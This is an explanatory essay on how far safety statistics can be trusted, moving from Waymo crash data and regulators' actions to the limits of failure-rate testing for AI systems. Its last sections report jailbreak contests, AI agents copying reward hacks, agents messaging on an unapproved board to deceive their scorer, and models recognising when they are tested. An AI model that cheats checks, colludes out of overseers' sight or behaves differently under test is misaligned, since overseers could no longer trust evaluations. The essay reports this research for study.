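Knowing the source seems to matter a great deal. *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (Digital Health Insights, 2025) describes an experiment in which 300 people rated medical advice without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written it. They found the AI's answers more trustworthy than the doctors', even when the AI was wrong. This makes it unlikely that people dislike the advice itself, though it isn't a reason to trust the AI.

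### A car that is 10% safer

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) is the closest test of equal records on the road. It surveyed 4,566 Americans in three studies. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to choose the most convenient analysis afterwards.

The first study included 1,745 people from a nationally representative sample. Half of them imagined that Uber and Lyft offered self-driving cars, and the other half imagined that the companies published a safety level for each human driver. Everyone then chose the lowest safety level at which they would accept a ride, from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents).

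Only 11% of respondents said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. This is worrying if people's answers predict their behaviour. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that introducing driverless cars once they are 10% safer could save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

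People demanded much of the same safety from human drivers. The difference was clear only at high levels of safety, where significantly more people would accept a human driver than a self-driving car when either was 75% or 90% safer than the average driver. When either was only 10% safer, slightly more people accepted the car, perhaps because some enthusiasts would ride in almost any self-driving car.

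Participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. People who thought they were safer drivers demanded more safety from the car.

The first study's scale did not let people rate themselves worse than average, and the researchers suspected that some had misread it as a ranking. In the second study, 896 people ranked themselves among American drivers, and the median respondent claimed to drive more safely than 76% of them. People again demanded more of a self-driving car than of a human driver at all but the lowest levels of safety. This question was also confusing, because it explained safety in terms of the lifetime risk of dying in a crash but asked for a ranking. The difference between the two groups is more reliable than the exact thresholds, because both groups used the same scale.

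If people demand so much because they overrate themselves, correcting their self-image should make them less demanding. The third study tested this on 1,925 people. The researchers told half of them that most people consider themselves better than average, and gave driving as one example. These participants ranked their own driving at about the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the other half.

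They also became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly. Over the whole study, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Self-image had predicted how safe people wanted the car to be in the first two studies, but changing their self-image did not significantly change that demand. Some people may choose high numbers on any scale, which would produce the earlier correlation without one answer causing the other.

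Peng Liu and colleagues estimated the difference in another way in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). They asked 499 people whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable, for either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. They compared the risk levels that the same share of people accepted for each type of vehicle. To be tolerable, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75% to 80% less risk. Half of the respondents hoped for about a hundredth of the current traffic risk.

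Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes would make its cars about 5.6 times as safe by that measure, enough to meet the first standard but not the second. But both surveys asked about imaginary vehicles, and Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when they can order a real one.

### Which demands are reasonable?

Turning down a car that is 10% safer than average can be reasonable for a careful driver, because the average includes drunk and reckless drivers. If 90 careful drivers have one crash each in ten years and ten reckless drivers have 11 each, the 100 drivers have 200 crashes, an average of two each. A car that is 10% safer than average would have 1.8 crashes over the same period. That is about nine fewer than a reckless driver has, but almost one more than a careful driver has.

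In this example, 90 out of 100 drivers could also truthfully say that half of all crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer of 66% in the first study is therefore weaker evidence of vanity than it appears. The rankings in the second study are better evidence, because half of the respondents placed themselves in roughly the top quarter.

A careful driver thus has good reason to want more than a 10% improvement before letting a car drive itself. But this does not justify holding a self-driving taxi to a higher standard than a human taxi driver with the same record, because how well the passenger drives is irrelevant to both rides.

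Loss of control is another possible reason. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) describes handing a decision to an algorithm as giving up control in exchange for a better result. Valuing control for its own sake is not irrational, although small adjustments can make a good forecast worse. A taxi passenger gives up less control by switching to a driverless car, since she does not steer in either case. But she can ask a human driver to slow down or stop, and might reasonably doubt that a driverless car would respond as well.

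People may also object to the kind of mistake a machine makes. Shariff and colleagues discuss "betrayal aversion", an especially strong reaction to harm from something that is supposed to protect us. In an experiment they cite, people preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm. If that harm is as bad as the disease, the second vaccine is safer, with a total risk of 1.01%, about half that of the first. A driverless car that is meant to prevent crashes but causes one may provoke the same reaction.

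A better reason to take unfamiliar mistakes seriously is that if a driverless car enters an obviously closed lane, every car with the same software may do the same thing tomorrow. We learn much less about other drivers from one drunk driver. A strange mistake can also suggest that the engineers never tested for that situation. Over enough miles, the crash rate will include the consequences of such mistakes, but only if the software and the roads stay much the same. Until then, a passenger has good reason to ask what went wrong and whether the company has fixed it.

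This could justify some of the extra safety that people demanded of self-driving cars. The surveys specified how safe the car or driver would be, but respondents may have doubted that anyone could know this as reliably for a new machine as for an experienced driver. The choices of Dietvorst's participants are harder to defend. Many chose the forecaster that made larger mistakes, even though they had watched the model and the human forecast the same outcomes, the task did not change, and no one's safety was at stake.

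## How have the public and regulators responded to driverless-car safety statistics?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. For comparison, Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of five metropolitan areas. The counts below are calculated from the rates and percentages it publishes.

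| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag goes off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo counts these crashes no matter who caused them, and includes injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. The 95% reduction is less certain than the 82% because it is based on only three crashes. With worse luck, the same cars might have had eight or nine, a reduction of about 85%. Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

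### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's own crashes are fairly easy to count, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, makes companies report them. Estimating a comparable crash rate for human drivers takes more work. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where the taxis operate. They keep only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and then make two adjustments.

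One correction is for crashes that are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the researchers scale up the count of human drivers' crashes to include them. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. The researchers do not correct the other two rows of the table, which probably makes Waymo's cars look slightly worse there than they are.

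The other adjustment is for where in a city the taxis drive. Suppose that human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If the taxis do 70% of their driving downtown, it is fairer to compare them with people who do the same:

0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8

A fleet with one injury crash per million miles would look 64% safer by the first figure and 79% safer by the second. The second is the better comparison, but a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell how much it depends on that choice. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo cannot make a similar adjustment for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the figures are of little use to a city like Detroit.

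Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. The version at 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. It found 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

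Researchers outside Waymo have reached similar results. IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own, which is good evidence that Waymo did not get its result by choosing a convenient method. IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and it could not calculate a rate for any other company because none publishes enough data.

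The institute's results varied a lot between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little. Collision Repair Mag notes that it covers about 555,000 miles, over which human drivers would have only about two such crashes at the average rate for all four cities.

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police records. In a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars. The reduction was 90% compared with recent human-driven models, so the newness of Waymo's cars can explain only a small part of the difference.

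### What critics dispute

In February 2026, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, complained in a letter to a Senate committee that 45% of the crashes Waymo reports involve no passengers (Hawkins, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*). Crashes without passengers put fewer people at risk of injury, regardless of how well the car drives.

Jang measured this effect using driverless crashes from several companies between 2021 and 2024. Somebody was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of human crashes. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap:

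(0.438 − 0.281) / (0.656 − 0.281) ≈ 0.42

This gap is about how often a crash injures someone, but Waymo's 82% reduction also reflects how seldom its cars crash. As a rough check, if all Waymo's crashes had injured people as often as the ones with passengers did, its 183 injury crashes would become about 285, still 72% below the human figure. Waymo also points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags are down by 82% too. A city can reasonably count the empty seats in a taxi on its way to a customer as a safety benefit, but the customer will be riding inside, so the 72% is probably a better guide for her.

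The campaign group also says that about 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes still rose from about a sixth of the total to nearly half, because intersection crashes fell much further, from 404 to 15. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them, while human drivers do each about equally often. Sharp braking by the taxis might still cause some rear-end crashes, although Jang found no sign of it in how the cars were moving at impact.

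Shaun Kildare, the group's research director, calls Waymo's mileage "a drop in the bucket" beside the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. This objection is weak because the precision of the comparison depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo has had, and hardly at all on its share of national mileage. A fleet as safe as Waymo's might by chance have had from about 157 to 212 injury crashes, which is still far below the comparison figure of 1,024.

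Others accept the comparison with human drivers but think the standard is too low. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than people is better than nothing but still leaves far too much danger. Waymo tests its software against a stricter standard, a model of a sober, attentive driver. But it says it cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

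Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cautions in an interview with Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles are constantly changing, so today's taxi may differ from the ones that drove many of the miles behind its safety statistics (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*). Waymo pools the data from all its versions and says that separating them would leave too few miles in each group.

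The published totals partly answer him. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes at the end of 2025. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives the same figure for the end of March, and it was unchanged at the end of June, even though the company had driven about a third of its total mileage in the first half of 2026. Its newer software therefore seems to be about as safe on average as the old. But an update could make the cars better at intersections and worse at roadworks while barely changing the average.

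Two omissions mattered more than any of these disputes. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven relatively few miles on freeways, and IIHS also left freeways out. Waymo's comparison also excludes incidents that do not end in a crash. In March 2026, a Waymo taxi reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Hawkins notes that such incidents rarely appear in the data companies have to report.

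### Would people take a perfectly safe taxi?

Many Americans say they would turn down a driverless taxi even if its record were perfect. In March 2026, the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research group, asked 2,081 consumers to choose between a "100 percent safe" robotaxi and a taxi with a human driver. Hawkins reported the results in The Verge article *Most people still don't want anything to do with robotaxis*. Only 12% chose the robotaxi, while 56% chose the human driver and the rest chose neither. When the robotaxi was discounted by $5, 19% chose it and 48% chose the human driver.

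Taken literally, this refusal is more extreme than any in the bus experiments, because nobody can improve on 100%. Wells's mock jurors had an 80% probability and wanted something better. Shariff and colleagues, by contrast, let people name a level of safety that would satisfy them.

The respondents may not have believed that the robotaxi was 100% safe. No real vehicle is, and many people think driverless taxis are dangerous. Auto Service World's *Consumers cool on autonomous vehicles* describes another poll by the same group, in which more than half called driverless taxis dangerous and only 5% considered them safe. People with that opinion would find it hard to answer as though the danger had gone. The assumption may still have had some effect. When the pollsters asked only whether people would ride in a robotaxi, 53% said no, and when they added that it was 100% safe, 42% said they would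 never consider it. But the answer options may have differed, so this is only weak evidence.

Pollsters could learn more by asking people how risky they thought the imaginary ride would be and looking only at those who said there was no risk. Without that question, the 12% includes both people who reject the safety claim and people who accept it but want a human driver for another reason. The second group may be large, since 32% said they would prefer a human even if robotaxis were safe and cheaper. They might enjoy the conversation, want help with their luggage or worry about drivers losing their jobs. At least a third of respondents also said they did not use taxis or ride-hailing and had no plans to, so their answers are a poor guide to how they judge safety evidence.

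People elsewhere may be less reluctant. In a survey of 31 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that 36% of people would feel safe in a self-driving car and 36% would not. More Americans now expect driverless cars soon, whether or not they want them. According to *Most Americans Believe Driverless Cars Are Coming*, 31% told Gallup that the cars would be in common use within five years, up from 19% in 2018.

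Opinion is more favourable where Waymo already operates. Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* on an earlier Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report survey of more than 3,000 people. In Waymo's service areas, 52% said robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Among parents, 30% in those areas were willing to let their children ride in one, compared with 12% elsewhere.

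Seeing the cars every day may have changed people's minds. Waymo also did not choose its cities at random, and places such as San Francisco may have had more residents who liked new technology before the taxis arrived. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after a launch and compare them with people in a city with no launch.

Even if exposure makes people more accepting, it may not convince them of the safety statistics. J.D. Power, a consumer research company, found that nearly 60% of people who had ridden in robotaxis did not think the taxis drove any better than humans, about the same share as among people who had never ridden in one. Passengers may have decided that the taxis were safe enough, or just got used to them.

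Waymo still has plenty of customers. It provides more than half a million rides a week, and if the 12% in the poll is representative, it amounts to more than 30 million American adults. A company can do good business with a small minority, but its cars share the road with everyone else, and 45% of respondents in the poll that Auto Service World describes thought driverless taxis should be illegal.

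### The California freeway order

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. It paused the service the following May after some of its cars drove into active construction zones. In June it filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen such incidents on freeways, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The recall covered nearly 4,000 vehicles. A driverless-car recall often means new software or a limit on where the car may drive, rather than a trip to a garage. Waymo began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July.

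On 5 November 2026, three Waymo taxis drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo taxi on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break, using their cars to slow or hold back the traffic behind them. A video shared widely online shows an officer swerving in front of the taxi to slow it down. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zone incidents.

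The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). According to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), the cars had continued to do this despite earlier restrictions and attempts to correct the problem. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in other states, although no order required it to.

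Waymo has to show that it has fixed the problem before its taxis can return to California's freeways. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The department has not set a timetable. The taxis can still use California's surface streets.

The DMV could issue its order without rejecting Waymo's crash statistics, although news reports presented the two together as if it had rejected them. The 82% figure comes from surface streets, so it is the wrong base rate for a decision about freeways. Even a good freeway crash rate would not have answered the department's question, because a taxi that drives through a work zone and happens to hit no one does not add to the crash count. Three taxis also made the same mistake on the same day, which suggests a fault in their shared software more than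 bad luck.

The DMV did not base its finding on a comparison with human drivers, who also sometimes drive into closed lanes. In this respect, it treated Waymo much as it might treat a human driver, though the finding could look like a double standard. Licensing authorities may suspend the licence of a person who repeatedly drives into roadworks, and they do not excuse him because he or other drivers of his age have few accidents.

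Because of the order, some passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will go with a human driver instead. If Waymo's freeway crash rate is as low as its rate on surface streets, a few more of them will be hurt, but workers in construction zones will be safer. Weighing these effects would require a freeway crash comparison, which Waymo says it plans to publish once it has driven enough miles.

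### School buses and Cruise

Federal investigators had already challenged Waymo over another hazard, after its taxis in Austin drove past stopped school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 to correct the problem, but people reported more incidents afterwards. In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to about 6 before it hit the child, who had minor injuries.

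NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened inquiries. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, then defended the company before a Senate committee. According to Shepardson's Reuters report, he said in his *Written Testimony* (2026) that Waymo's cars had "10 times fewer" serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance. That comparison is relevant to senators deciding whether the country should have more driverless cars, but it doesn't show whether the December update works, which is what a parent in Austin wants to know. Each new report of a taxi passing a bus was evidence that the update did not work.

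The suspension of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, also concerned the company's honesty. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

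According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and the officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired later found that its staff had tried to play the full video, possibly with a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

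*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco and found that Waymo's rate was below the human benchmark, while Cruise's was significantly above it. Yet California had allowed Cruise to expand its paid service less than three months before the suspension. The suspension was a response to one terrible incident in October and the company's account of it.

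Withholding information also makes the statistics less trustworthy. Companies write the crash reports that researchers use to calculate crash rates, so a regulator who catches a company leaving out part of one crash has reason to doubt its other reports. This is the doubt about the model that Steele and Colyvan describe, and more miles don't remove it if the same company reports them.

### What officials reacted to

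In all three cases, officials acted on something specific a car had done, despite Waymo's good average. The freeway case seems to have become worse because the problem recurred after a promised fix. Waymo was able to make changes and resume its rides after the May incidents, but the DMV banned it when the incursions continued.

However, regulators do not always stop a whole service when they find a hazard. In August 2026, two months after the freeway recall, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle. Its letter, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), notes that the DMV had already approved both. The approval is consistent with the idea that officials give companies a chance to correct mistakes. It also shows that officials can limit their response to the place where the hazard occurs,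 since a problem with freeway construction zones is a poor reason to keep taxis out of another neighbourhood.

The school-bus case is a counterexample that is harder to explain. Waymo's taxis repeated the mistake after a recall, as they did on the freeway, but federal regulators responded with an investigation and the company kept operating in Austin. The difference may reflect officials' legal powers more than how seriously they took the danger. The California DMV can restrict permits it issues, while federal regulators mostly deal with unsafe vehicles through investigations and recalls.

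It is also hard to separate the effect of candour from other influences, because there are so few cases, most of them in one state. Cruise lost all its driverless permits and Waymo lost only its access to freeways, as we would expect if regulators punish concealment more than error. But Cruise's car had also seriously injured someone, and Cruise had a worse crash rate. Publicity may also have had an influence, because the video of the highway patrol had spread widely before anyone outside the DMV and Waymo knew about the freeway order.

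People may also remember recalls longer than percentages, as eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* suggests. Reimer thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about their cars' limitations, including how often remote staff have to help. But he also expects driverless cars to need a far better safety record than human drivers to become widespread.

The focus on hazards leaves federal regulators unable to calculate companies' crash rates. NHTSA set up its crash-reporting system mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, and it requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Under that system alone, a company's cars could crash far more often than human drivers, and regulators might not notice if no single incident was strange enough to attract attention. IIHS warns that the system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless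 cars. California's new driverless-car rules require broader reporting, according to Sierra Daily News.

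## How much can a failure rate establish about an AI system?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel before their record alone could show that they were as safe as human drivers. They began with the best possible test result, no failures. The same arithmetic applies to repeated tests of a chatbot or any other AI system.

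Suppose that a chatbot has a probability p of giving a harmful answer each time someone uses it. Its chance of getting through one trial safely is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n. A chatbot with a high failure rate would be unlikely to get through many trials, so a perfect record lets us rule out high values of p. By convention, we rule out any value that would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is called the 95% upper limit:

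(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Showing with the same confidence that the chatbot fails less than once in a million uses takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is one failure.

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock found that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they did no worse. A fleet of 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo taxi, the company's 271.3 million driverless miles would fall just short.

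That distance only shows that the death rate is below a limit. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes far more driving, because the estimate has to rest on about 96 deaths:

(1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96

96 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 8.8 billion miles

The 100 test cars would need about 400 years, or longer if they were safer than human drivers, because the 96 deaths would take longer to occur.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025) quotes a mailing-list discussion in which Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called the 400-year figure "just silly". Jones asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use at all. Jones's fleet could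 provide evidence for that decision only after 100,000 unproven cars were on the road.

Chatbots have the same problem on a shorter timescale. A chatbot with 5 million conversations a day would reach 3 million in about 14 hours, but its users would be the test subjects.

### Lessons from aircraft software

Strigini and his colleague Bev Littlewood had made a similar argument about software in 1993. Their example was commercial aviation, where a manufacturer might want to claim less than one accident in a billion flying hours. By the formula above, supporting that claim takes about 3 billion hours without an accident, which a thousand aircraft flying around the clock would need more than 340 years to complete.

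Littlewood and Strigini treated testing as a way to update an existing belief. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a new aircraft meets its safety target, but think there is a 10% chance that it has a design flaw that causes one accident every 100,000 hours. They then fly it for 5,000 hours without an accident. A flawed aircraft would do the same about 95% of the time, so the probability of a flaw falls only from 10% to about 9.6%. Almost all the engineers' confidence still comes from the evidence they had before the test flights, such as their analysis of the design. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this kind of evidence could justify a claim of one accident in a billion hours either.

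Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They also considered a common way to make software more reliable: having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the output that most versions agree on. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail independently, both should fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But versions written by separate teams often fail on the same difficult inputs. Engineers would have to show that the failures were independent, which could take as much testing as they had hoped to avoid.

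Strigini points out that aviation's good record does not remove the difficulty. Most types of large airliner have had few accidents, but regulators certifying a new type have to decide whether it will be another safe one or one of the rare types that kill many passengers before anyone fixes the design. The record of the other types is bare statistical evidence about the new one.

### Trials that are not independent or typical

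The 3/n formula assumes the test questions are a random sample of what the system will face in use. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a type of request that the testers never thought of and that the model always fails. The true failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, even if the model has passed 3 million tests. The formula also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the people or programs checking the answers miss half of the harmful ones, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

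Attackers make the sample even less typical, because they choose their questions to make the model fail. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people try to do this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes the November 2026 contest, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The hardest model to break failed in 0.3% of attempts. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker can also learn from each attempt and share a method that works. Skill seems to matter too, since only about a quarter of the participants succeeded. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that "no model came out clean" in an earlier contest with more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models.

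Independence is a problem even without attackers. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so running the same prompt on many copies adds much less information than trying new prompts. Statisticians can estimate how much less:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of runs per prompt, and r measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 prompts 100 times each, for a total of 3 million trials, and r is 0.5. The effective number of trials is about 59,000. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in a million if all the trials were independent.

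Copies of a model can also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used more than 20,000 AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A failure rate measured on agents working alone could therefore be far too low for the same agents working as a team.

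Something similar has happened outside a planned experiment. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The agents were supposed to be isolated, and they were looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them.

Chambers, a systems engineer, argues that a record of safe operating hours stops supporting any safety claim as soon as someone edits the software or adjusts the numbers inside a neural network. To show what a small change can do, he cites a single faulty firewall rule that took down a large part of the web when the internet company Cloudflare introduced it in July 2019.

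Chambers goes too far if he means the old record becomes worthless, since Waymo's injury-crash rate has stayed about the same through many updates. But a developer who relies on an old record needs some reason to think the update did not introduce a new danger. Developers can rarely collect a new record after every update. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, driving another 275 million miles would take about a year and a half, and its software changes every few weeks.

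### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Researchers have found ways to learn more from each trial than whether the answer was harmful, which is all the 3/n formula uses. A language model chooses its words at random from a range of possibilities, so a question that got a safe answer once might get a harmful one on another try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a question gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability. For some behaviours, they could calculate this probability directly from the model, without waiting for a harmful answer.

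Their method uses the riskiest questions in a small test to predict how risky the worst question will be in a larger set. They found that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability tends to shrink toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the factor is 0.75. The first two rows come from a test, and the last two are forecasts.

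| Number of questions | −ln(probability) | Chance that the riskiest question gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 1 in 49 |

The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer about a serious problem, but with a forecast of 1 in 10,000, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. In tests of the worst question, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

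They also found that the total risk could be high even if no single question was very risky. If people ask 500,000 questions that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is more than 99%.

Other researchers deliberately make failures more common and then correct for it, a technique called importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a version of the model altered to be less safe. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original, the researchers count it as one-thousandth of a failure each time it appears. The paper reports estimates of probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Ordinary testing with that many samples would find no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

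A developer can learn from this how often the model fails on one prompt, but not which prompts people will use. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also studies one prompt at a time. It argues that developers need such estimates because a one-in-a-billion failure could still happen many times if more than a billion people run AI agents continuously.

Engineers use the same approach for robots and vehicles. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the certification company DNV, describes a car that follows another and has to brake safely. DNV's researchers first look for the combinations of speed and distance where a crash becomes possible, then run most of their simulations near that boundary. They also simulate some normal driving in case they have misplaced the boundary. After weighting the results, they can state an upper limit on the failure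 probability, but the limit is only as reliable as the simulator and the assumptions about normal driving.

Forecasting has similar limits. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test questions and the real ones came from the same source, and that attackers did not adapt to the model. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the test, whereas a popular chatbot may get billions a day. These methods reduce the number of trials a developer needs, but they do not account for a model that behaves differently during testing.

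### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It threatens the link between test results and behaviour in real use more seriously than the other problems do. A developer can add types of question that a test left out, but if the model recognises every question as a test, adding more questions that it also recognises will not show how it behaves in real use.

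*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked each model questions about them, such as whether the person seemed to have a real need for the answer. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the two groups. At 0.89, a model given one transcript of each kind would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time.

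The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones. All three companies have since released models that may well be even better at recognising tests. Small differences between models' scores mean little because the scores depended partly on which questions the researchers asked and which models produced the transcripts.

Li and colleagues also review earlier measurements. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 across a wide range of transcripts, and up to 0.95 when the model was acting as an agent. The same year, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

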